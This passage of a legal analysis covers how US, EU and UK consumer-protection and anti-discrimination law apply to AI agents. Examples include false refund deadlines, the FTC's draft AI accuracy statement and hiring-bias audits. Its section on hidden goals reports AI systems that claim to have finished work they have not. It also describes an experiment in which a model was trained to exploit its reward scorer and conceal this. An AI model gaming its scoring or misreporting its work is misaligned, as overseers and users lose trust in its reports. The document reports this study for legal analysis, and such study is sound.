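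Pressure can be unfair even when the seller hides nothing. In a 1960s case, salesmen for the Holland Furnace Company dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. An AI travel agent could do something similar by cancelling a customer's booking before quoting a higher price for a new one. Most high-pressure selling is harder to challenge because, under FTC policy, distress alone does not normally make a practice unfair. An agent that sends fifteen pleading messages in an evening may not be acting unfairly unless someone loses money or comes to harm.

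The test can also cover a company that releases a product carelessly. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), Neovi's website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used the site to draw on strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court held Neovi liable for its own practice, even though others committed the fraud. The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites, similarly concerned the use of facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. But Neovi had reason to believe that fraud was widespread on its site. A vendor whose agent passed sensible tests and then misbehaved for the first time would be much harder to hold liable. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case suggests that its current leaders would want evidence that the vendor had some warning.

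### Weighing the lost refunds against a check

The practice in dispute is using the agent without a check, so the fair comparison is with the same agent used with one. The retailer would argue that its agent benefits customers by answering them at any hour, but the agent could do that with a check too. Software to compare every deadline with the order record cost $5,000, and the customers lost $48,000. The money the retailer kept does not count as a benefit to consumers. Even if some of it led to lower prices, other shoppers would gain at the expense of the 1,200 customers.

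Reading 25 random conversations would have been much cheaper and probably enough. If 12% of conversations contain a false deadline, the chance that none of the 25 does is 0.88²⁵, or about 4%. An employee paid $25 an hour who spent six minutes on each conversation would take two and a half hours and cost about $63. If the employee had done this after the first day and the retailer had stopped the agent, customers would have lost about $800 instead of $48,000.

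These figures were calculated with hindsight. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), about a hotel company's poor data security, a federal appeals court described weighing the probability and expected size of the harm against the cost of better precautions. That is close to Judge Hand's formula for negligence. A retailer with good reason to expect almost no errors could therefore defend a lighter check, but at $63 it would have difficulty defending having none.

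An unfairness claim would probably fail, however, if only 12 of the 10,000 customers had received a false deadline. They would have lost $480 between them, and a $5,000 check would have cost about ten times that. Reading 25 conversations would have had only about a 3% chance of finding one of these errors. The 12 messages would still be deceptive, because the deception test does not weigh costs against benefits.

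### European and British rules

European law is particularly clear that a trader's intent does not matter. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts must be able to stop a misleading practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently, or that anyone lost money.

One European case closely resembles the refund example. A Hungarian cable customer asked his provider when the period he had paid for would end, and the company gave him the wrong date. He timed his cancellation to that date and received an extra bill of about €18. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice. It did not matter that the company had made an honest mistake or that the customer could have found the right date himself. The retailer's argument about its website would therefore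 fail in an EU court.

A trader that makes a misleading statement can't excuse it by showing that it took care. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel company's brochure claimed exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had promised this but broke their promise without the company's knowledge. The court held that the claim could be misleading even if the company had been careful. A retailer that received an outdated policy file from a reliable vendor would be in much the same position.

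The trader's duty of care, or professional diligence, matters mainly where there is no false statement. A practice is unfair if the trader falls short of the skill and care that customers can reasonably expect, and if this is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. A European enforcer could use this rule against a retailer that never checked its agent, without having to estimate whether the losses exceeded the cost of a check. Under a separate rule, putting disproportionate barriers in the way of someone's contractual rights can be an aggressive practice, a category that also includes harassment and undue influence.

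The United Kingdom kept this structure after leaving the EU and updated it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Intent and care matter more in criminal cases. Prosecutors must prove that a trader acted knowingly or recklessly if they charge it with a breach of professional diligence. They do not have to prove this for a misleading statement, but the trader can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions and that the offence resulted from, for example, a mistake or another person's act. An AI agent is not a person, so the retailer could not blame it as a supermarket might blame a careless store manager. The retailer would have to argue that the false deadlines were a mistake or an accident, and that defence would be weak if it had never read any of the chats.

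### The FTC's draft on "suppression of accuracy"

Most of the FTC's deception cases about AI have concerned advertising, but its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the deception test to the objectives that companies build into their models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to produce the statement. The agency published the draft on July 7, 2026 and took comments until July 31. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC appears not to have adopted or withdrawn it since. A final version would not have the force of law, but it would indicate which cases the agency wants to bring.

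According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the FTC believes that AI companies have promised, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for as well as the technology allows. On this theory, a company that secretly steers a model towards some other objective misleads its users. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The draft statement treats the company's motive as irrelevant, whether it is "profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else" (quoted in Szóka, Jung and Boulton, *Comments of TechFreedom*, 2026).

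The theory applies beyond the political examples because the motive is irrelevant. A vendor that secretly tuned a customer service agent to discourage refunds would also be steering it towards an objective users did not expect.

The FTC treats hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, differently from undisclosed steering. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that hallucinations come from limits on technology and resources, not from design decisions, and so do not violate Section 5 by themselves. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that developers decide how readily a model should guess when it is unsure, so the rate of hallucination is partly a design decision too.

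That objection is right, but investigators could still distinguish the two by checking who benefits from the errors. An agent that miscounts days should sometimes give customers too much time. If all 1,200 wrong dates are too early and save the retailer money, random error is an unlikely explanation. But an outdated policy with a shorter deadline would produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to rule that out first.

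The retailer could not use the FTC's treatment of hallucinations as a defence. The draft covers what companies imply about the general accuracy of the AI systems they market. The ordinary deception test applies to the retailer's specific false statement about its own refunds.

A company can avoid liability under the draft by telling users clearly that its model puts other objectives ahead of those they asked for or would expect. The FTC would not accept a line in the terms of service or a single notice that later marketing obscures. The further the objective is from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. Arnold & Porter points out that companies still cannot tell whether a simple statement would be enough, such as one explaining that outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law.

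### Colorado and preemption

The FTC's main example of a state law that could lead to undisclosed steering is Colorado's AI statute, revised in May 2026. The statute may make AI companies liable when their customers use AI products in discriminatory ways, and the FTC is concerned that a developer might alter its model's outputs to reduce this risk without telling users. The FTC Act does not expressly displace state law, so the agency relies on implied preemption, which applies where state and federal law conflict.

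Courts find such a conflict when nobody can comply with both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC's disclosure rule weakens the argument that compliance with both is impossible. A developer could comply with both by changing its outputs to satisfy Colorado and plainly telling users that it did. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might instead call the Colorado law an obstacle, because the law pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is coherent, but it depends on predicting how developers will react.

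In its comment on the draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) argues that a policy statement is the wrong place to settle the question. It notes that courts examine conflicts law by law, and that the Supreme Court has refused to rely on an agency's bare assertion that a state law is an obstacle. Public Knowledge, a technology policy non-profit, and the digital rights groups Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires a company to deceive. A developer that ignored Colorado's statute because of the draft would be taking a considerable risk.

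### Do users expect what the FTC thinks they expect?

The FTC's draft depends on a claim about what reasonable users believe, but the agency cites no survey or complaint data to support it. The Lawyers' Committee and eight other civil rights organisations add that the agency documents no case of a company deceiving a user by complying with a state AI law or a civil rights law. They also cite polls showing that many Americans distrust AI.

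People may doubt that a chatbot gets its facts right, though, and still assume that it is trying to help them, so general distrust does not refute the FTC. A better survey would ask what people think the system is trying to do. Some evidence suggests that users check little. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), cites Pew Research Center findings that 60% of American adults read AI summaries of search results and that users click on the sources cited in a summary 1% of the time. FDD calls the draft an important step but wants the FTC to go further and treat hidden influence by hostile foreign governments as a material omission.

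Users may also expect different things from different products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the FTC's own footnotes quote xAI promoting Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic promoting Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who chooses a model advertised as safe should not be surprised when it declines some requests. The ACLU argues that consumers may reasonably expect an AI system to obey the law, including anti-discrimination law. If so, a developer that adjusts a hiring model to comply is doing what users expect.

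The critics also dispute that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen notes that early facial recognition systems worked well on white men but badly on women and people with darker skin, and that better training data made them more accurate overall. The Lawyers' Committee describes a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants, and finds it bizarre that fixing the system could count as deception. The FTC could answer that it objects only to changes that intentionally make outputs worse. But it offers no method for deciding which outputs are worse, and for many questions there may not be one. ZwillGen asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, and each gave a different, defensible list.

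### The free-speech objection

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech, and wrote that it was "no job for government" to correct the balance of private expression. Many commenters on the draft apply the same reasoning to AI models. They argue that choosing what a model will discuss and how it will answer resembles editing, and that the FTC cannot decide whether answers are neutral without judging their content.

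Groups that otherwise disagree share this objection. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws but oppose the draft because enforcing it would require officials to compare a company's stated ideology with its model's answers. The Cato Institute similarly credits the FTC with drawing attention to speech problems in state laws but urges it to use its own powers with restraint.

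The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating what companies tell customers about a product, and that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. Szóka and colleagues answer that in 2004 the agency declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The slogan was advertising, but the FTC's chairman at the time saw no way to judge it without judging the news itself. The agency has, however, successfully challenged advertising for books. In a case about a book on type 2 diabetes, a federal court declined to assess the book's medical claims but found that two claims in its advertising were misrepresentations.

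Requiring disclosure also raises a constitutional problem, because the government has the most freedom to require disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and a company's admission that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither. Public Knowledge and the other two groups suggest that a rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because a prompt is an existing document whose wording is not in dispute. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Such a rule would expose an instruction to refuse refunds, but not an objective the model learned in training.

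The free-speech objection has little force in most disputes about AI agents in business. Szóka and colleagues accept that an AI system may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. The ACLU distinguishes a model's speech from its use in decisions about jobs, housing or credit, and regards that use as conduct that governments can regulate. A retailer's statement about its own refund deadline is commercial speech, which the Constitution does not protect if it is false.

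### When nobody chose the hidden goal

The FTC's draft deals with objectives that a company chooses and errors that come from the limits of the technology, but some misaligned behaviour fits neither category. *Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, describes how a model can absorb human-like aims from its training text, and how later training by trial and reward can push it to pursue goals more coherently. The developer may not have wanted any of those goals. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that current AIs often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not. Such a system behaves as if it wanted to look successful, which is not what its user asked for.

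Under the draft, this developer has probably not steered its model, because the FTC is concerned with intentional design. The developer could call the goal a technological limitation and ask for it to be treated like a hallucination. That would be strange, because the user still gets a worse answer that serves an undisclosed objective, as in the cases the draft condemns, and cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

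The ordinary deception test is stricter because it does not require intent. If a developer advertises an agent that "always works for you" but the agent works to look successful, the claim is false even if the developer believed it. A company that writes "we train our agent to work for you" is safer, because that may be true regardless of how the training turned out. The FTC does not make this distinction when it describes what AI systems "aim" to do, since the aim could be the company's or the model's. FDD's proposal would also cover some influences the developer never chose, because foreign propaganda can enter a model through ordinary training data.

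Proving that a hidden goal exists would be difficult without the developer's cooperation. In an experiment that United Nations University summarises, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. It then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. A customer would be in the fourth team's position, whereas an enforcer with a subpoena could demand the access that the other three had.

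Disclosure would not help much either. A developer cannot disclose a goal it has not discovered, and users could not act on a warning that the agent "may have unknown objectives." The unfairness test fits better because it concerns the harm and the cost of preventing it. An enforcer would have to show that the goal caused substantial losses that users could not avoid, and that the developer skipped an affordable test that would probably have revealed the goal. If no such test existed, an unfairness claim against the developer would be weak, but the retailer would still be liable for the false deadlines its agent sent.

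## Proving discrimination by an agent that screens or selects people

An agent that screens job applicants can harm them without telling anyone anything false. Suppose an employer has an agent sort 1,000 applications for warehouse jobs, 500 from men and 500 from women. It advances 300 men and 210 women to an interview, although nobody told it to consider sex. The rejected women can try to prove disparate treatment, which requires intent, or disparate impact, which does not.

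### Intent when nobody gave the instruction

Title VII forbids an employer to reject someone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the test is whether the employer would have decided differently if the person's sex had been different. An investigator can run this test almost literally on an agent by resubmitting a rejected woman's application with only the name and pronouns changed. If the agent consistently rejects Danielle and advances Daniel over repeated runs, the applicant's sex changed the outcome.

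That proves causation, but perhaps not intent. No person at the employer chose to treat the two names differently, let alone because of the effect on women, as the *Feeney* test requires. The women could cite *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women on average live longer. The employer bore women no ill will, but it had openly sorted people by sex, which was enough for liability. *Manhart* would cover a model that takes sex as an input field. It fits less well when a language model infers sex from a first name without the employer's knowledge, and it is still unclear how courts will treat that case.

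Deliberately choosing a proxy, a neutral-looking trait that stands in for a protected one, is risky. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a man to stop his pension from vesting was not in itself age discrimination, even though years of service tend to rise with age. But the Court left room for a claim against an employer that targets pension status because it assumes those workers are older. An employer that tells its agent to prefer recent graduates to get young staff would be open to the same kind of claim. Since January 2026, an Illinois statute has barred employers that use AI from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

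Proxies that a model learns are harder to classify as disparate treatment or disparate impact. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental recruiting model at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". That word is so closely tied to sex that a court might treat it as sex. A two-year gap in someone's work history is tied to sex much more loosely, since many men have gaps and most women do not, so disparate impact is the more natural claim.

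Direct evidence of intent is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on the framework from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and she tries to show that it is false. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a jury that disbelieves the employer may infer intent without further evidence.

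Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, think this rule exposes employers that say they did not know their software was biased. They expect jurors to doubt such employers, citing Pew surveys in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. They describe the rule correctly, but a juror's distrust of hiring software is not evidence that a particular employer lied. An employer that ran sensible tests and found no bias will often be believable. An employer that cannot say why it rejected the applicant is in greater danger. *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) requires a reason specific enough for the plaintiff to contest, and "the agent gave her a low score" hardly qualifies unless someone can explain what the score measured.

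A person who gives a model a discriminatory aim still intends to discriminate. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for ending humanities grants because of their viewpoint. Creel and Rynarzewska report that she compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "the devil made me do it". That was a constitutional case, but the same excuse would also fail for an employer that asked an agent to find "young-sounding" applicants.

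### Measuring the disparity

A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

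In the warehouse example, the agent advanced 60% of the men and 42% of the women. The selection ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio does not show whether chance could explain the gap. For that, statisticians divide the difference between the two rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

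z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 51%. The typical chance variation is about 3.2 percentage points and the gap is 18 points, so z is about 5.7.

| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | 300 (60%) | 210 (42%) | 0.70 | 5.7 |
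| 50 men, 50 women | 30 (60%) | 21 (42%) | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 3,000 (60%) | 2,850 (57%) | 0.95 | 3.0 |

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations. With 1,000 applicants, an agent that treated men and women alike would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than once in ten million tries. With 100 applicants and the same ratio, it would do so about 7% of the time, so the women would need more evidence.

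The last row matters most for agents because they process so many applications. A three-point gap easily passes the four-fifths rule but is very unlikely to be due to chance. Courts disagree about whether such a small gap is enough. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned a drug test that more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed. A federal appeals court held that plaintiffs who showed the gap was unlikely to be due to chance did not also have to show that it was large in practical terms.

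An employer cannot answer these figures by pointing out that it eventually hired equal numbers of men and women. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) rejected that defence for a test that blocked people at an early stage, where a screening agent usually operates.

Disability claims often don't require such calculations. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Creel and Rynarzewska mention a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in March 2025 against HireVue and Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous applicant. After an AI video interview, she received automated feedback recommending that she "practice active listening".

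### The four-fifths rule today

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It was never a legal threshold. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. The federal personnel office then removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this removal to have little practical effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact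 Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The agency's agenda had projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Another firm, Seyfarth, notes that the record-keeping rules attached to the guidelines are being handled separately and more slowly.

Rescinding the guidelines would change less in court than one might expect. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Judges never had to follow the four-fifths rule and could keep using it as a rough guide. They could also keep using the z-test, which does not depend on the guidelines.

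### Justification and alternatives

Suppose the logs show that the agent marked down anyone with a work gap of two years or more, and that this explains most of the difference between men and women. The employer then has to justify the criterion. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job. By that standard, the employer would need evidence that people with gaps make worse warehouse workers. A vendor's claim that its agent is "94% accurate" would help only if accuracy meant predicting performance at work, rather than predicting whom the company's recruiters used to like.

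The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would require much less of employers. It treats selection procedures such as background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job-related, and would accept any practice that is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office argues that a stricter test pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits, and that the government may not pressure them to do so. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court required circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office views disparate impact only as a way to uncover hidden intent.

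This reading would be especially damaging to claims about AI agents. If the doctrine exists to expose an employer that secretly wanted fewer women, it is of little use when the employer had no such aim and its agent produced that result anyway.

The statute itself is the main difficulty for the opinion. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 partly to overturn *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), and said it was codifying "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had understood it before that decision. Even under *Wards Cove*, an insubstantial justification was not enough, so a test that accepts anything "rational, convenient, or helpful" may be easier on employers than the ruling Congress rejected. On alternatives, the statute requires courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office still quotes *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally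 effective once its cost is counted, though four justices had said much the same in 1988. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law but predicts that its arguments will appear in future challenges.

The Office also insists that plaintiffs prove causation carefully, but this may be less of an obstacle. Plaintiffs who can replay the same applications through the agent can change one criterion and measure the effect. If they had only an employer's workforce statistics, they would have to rule out many other explanations, such as differences in who applied.

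Replays can also help test less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose an expert reruns the 1,000 applications without the gap criterion, and the agent advances 295 men and 265 women, a ratio of 0.90. Recruiters then rate 82% of the original choices and 81% of the new ones as qualified, without knowing which version picked whom. The figures are invented, but such a study is feasible because different versions of a model often perform equally well overall while choosing different people. If the employer had seen the results and refused to switch, a court applying the older cases could well find for the women. The Office would reject an alternative whose effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", and the employer could try to argue that the one-point difference meets that standard, even though chance easily explains it.

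The law also limits how an employer may fix the problem. Title VII forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer cannot add points to women's scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. An employer that discards its agent's shortlist after checking the sex balance takes a similar risk.

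Dropping the gap criterion before the next vacancy is safer. *Ricci* allowed employers to consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a harder line and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the criterion also fails to predict performance, the employer should record that, since it is a reason unrelated to anyone's race or sex. (The FTC's objection to undisclosed bias correction concerns what AI companies tell their users, not whom an employer may interview.)

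### When the agent changes its criteria

Unlike a written test, which stays the same until somebody revises it, an agent may draw up new criteria for every vacancy, or give a work gap heavy weight in one application and ignore it in the next. The plaintiff must still identify a particular practice, unless the elements of the decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, Title VII lets the plaintiff challenge the whole process as one practice. The Supreme Court also held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) that disparate impact covers the subjective judgments of supervisors, which are little more consistent than an agent's.

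Group lawsuits are harder to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together over pay and promotions because Walmart had left those decisions to thousands of local managers, who had no common way of making them. An employer could argue that its agent's decisions vary in the same way. But an agent that uses one model and one system prompt for every decision is more like a single erratic manager than thousands of independent ones. The employer's argument is stronger if each branch wrote its own instructions, or if the vendor replaced the model halfway through the year.

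Changing criteria can also make a combined figure misleading. The warehouse results might break down like this:

| Period | Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 150 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 1.00 |
| Weeks 3–4 | 150 of 250 | 60 of 250 | 0.40 |
| All four weeks | 300 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.70 |

If the logs show that the agent started to penalise gaps in week 3, women who applied after that have a much stronger case than they would based on the total, while women who applied earlier have almost no case. The criteria the agent used in the first two weeks are also an obvious alternative, because the employer has already used them.

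Combining figures from different periods can also create a disparity that did not exist in any of them. Suppose the agent advances 60% of men and 60% of women in a week when 400 men and 100 women apply. It then becomes stricter and advances 30% of each in a week when 100 men and 400 women apply. Over both weeks it advances 270 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.67 times the men's. An investigator should therefore compare people whom the agent assessed under the same criteria, which requires a record of the criteria used for each decision.

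A plaintiff can also use the agent's inconsistency as evidence. If the agent excused a man's two-year employment gap and rejected a woman with the same gap and similar experience, she has the kind of comparison that courts look for in disparate treatment cases. The employer will also struggle to justify a criterion that its agent applied only sometimes. A study that validated the agent's choices in March may provide no evidence that the criteria it used in June were valid.

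### What audits of language models have found

Researchers test for hiring bias by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. Economists first did this with human recruiters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

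OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies.

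None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one model from the earlier generation.

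Other audits have found different patterns. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarises several, including a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which language models gave women higher scores than men with comparable résumés but gave Black men lower ones. An audit that averaged over both sexes could miss the penalty for Black men, because higher scores for Black women would partly cancel it out.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examines why results conflict. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when ranking several requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates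 together.

They did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Black-sounding names received hiring ratings about 0.05 points higher than white-sounding ones, a difference too small to remain significant after the correction. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was probably no more than half a percentage point in either direction. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, and the method reliably detected the larger ones.

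Their work suggests several ways for an audit to go wrong. When the four candidates were identical apart from their names, the models tied them every time. An auditor could mistake this for proof of fairness. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and usually recognised both sets as tests of bias, so the ties were not evidence either way. When the candidates also differed in quality, the models mentioned unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the ranking became informative.

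The candidate listed first also gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the study was too small to be sure that the effect of order was larger. An employer that enters candidates alphabetically could therefore create a disparity between ethnic groups, because their surnames are not spread evenly through the alphabet.

In one check by Vohra and Ravikiran, changing the wording of the instructions seemed to make the models strongly biased against Black candidates. They then noticed that the groups had received different applications. When they compared the groups on comparable applications, the difference almost disappeared. A lawyer who receives a striking audit result should ask whether the auditors made the same mistake.

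These audits cannot settle a case about a particular employer. Both used short prompts and fictitious candidates, mostly with reasoning switched off, and signalled race only through names. A deployed agent might have long instructions, search the web for each candidate, or write its own scoring sheet.

Swapping names tests for something close to disparate treatment, not for disparate impact. Because both candidates in a pair have the same work history, the test cannot detect a rule against work gaps. The warehouse agent could treat Daniel and Danielle identically and still advance far fewer women. A test of disparate impact needs the real applicants, or a realistic sample of them. New York City's Local Law 144 takes this approach. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish selection rates or scores by sex and race from a yearly independent audit. The law sets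 no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit shows that one group's selection rate is only 70% of another's.

A small gap in selection rates can affect many people. If a model advances 60% of white candidates and its rate for Black candidates is 2.12 points lower, the selection ratio is about 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet among a million Black applicants, 21,200 fewer would get an interview. A single employer might never receive enough applications to detect the gap, but a vendor that serves thousands of employers could.

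### The federal retreat and the claims that survive

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 announced a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible. The EEOC, which had already withdrawn its AI hiring guidance, later stopped investigating disparate impact charges. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to biases in AI hiring tools. In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

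Neither an executive order nor the withdrawal of a guideline can repeal a statute, so how either affects private plaintiffs depends on where their right to sue comes from.

| Area | What federal agencies did | Can a private plaintiff still claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, under Title VII | The EEOC stopped investigating, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion narrowed the test | Yes; Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991 |
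| Employment, age | The EEOC stopped investigating; the June 2026 opinion does not address age | Current employees can; courts disagree about outside applicants |
| Programmes with federal funding, under Title VI | In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations | No, and they could not before, because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in 2001 |
| Housing | In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its disparate impact rule | Yes; the Supreme Court recognised these claims in 2015 |
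| Lending | In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rule | Uncertain; the statute does not mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided |

Disparate-impact claims in lending are the most vulnerable to challenge because they have relied heavily on the Bureau's rule. After *Loper Bright*, a court has to interpret the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for itself, and it might notice that the act lacks the wording that persuaded the Supreme Court to accept disparate-impact claims in housing.

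Title VII claims have a much firmer legal basis. Applicants must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue even if the agency never investigates it. In that case, they lose a free investigation and the agency's power to demand an employer's records before a lawsuit. This loss is serious in AI cases because a rejected applicant has only a rejection email and doesn't know how the AI agent treated anyone else. Some suits have gone ahead anyway, including Mobley's case against Workday and *Harper v. Sirius XM* in Michigan, in which the plaintiff alleges that an AI applicant-tracking system perpetuated racial bias.

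Creel and Rynarzewska warn employers that a new administration in 2029 could pursue them for conduct in the final months of the current one. The risk is modest because applicants have only 180 days to file a charge, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. In January 2029, someone could file a new charge about a rejection in summer 2028, but generally not about one in 2026.

### Four state approaches

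State law has therefore become more important, but the states do not agree on what an employer must avoid.

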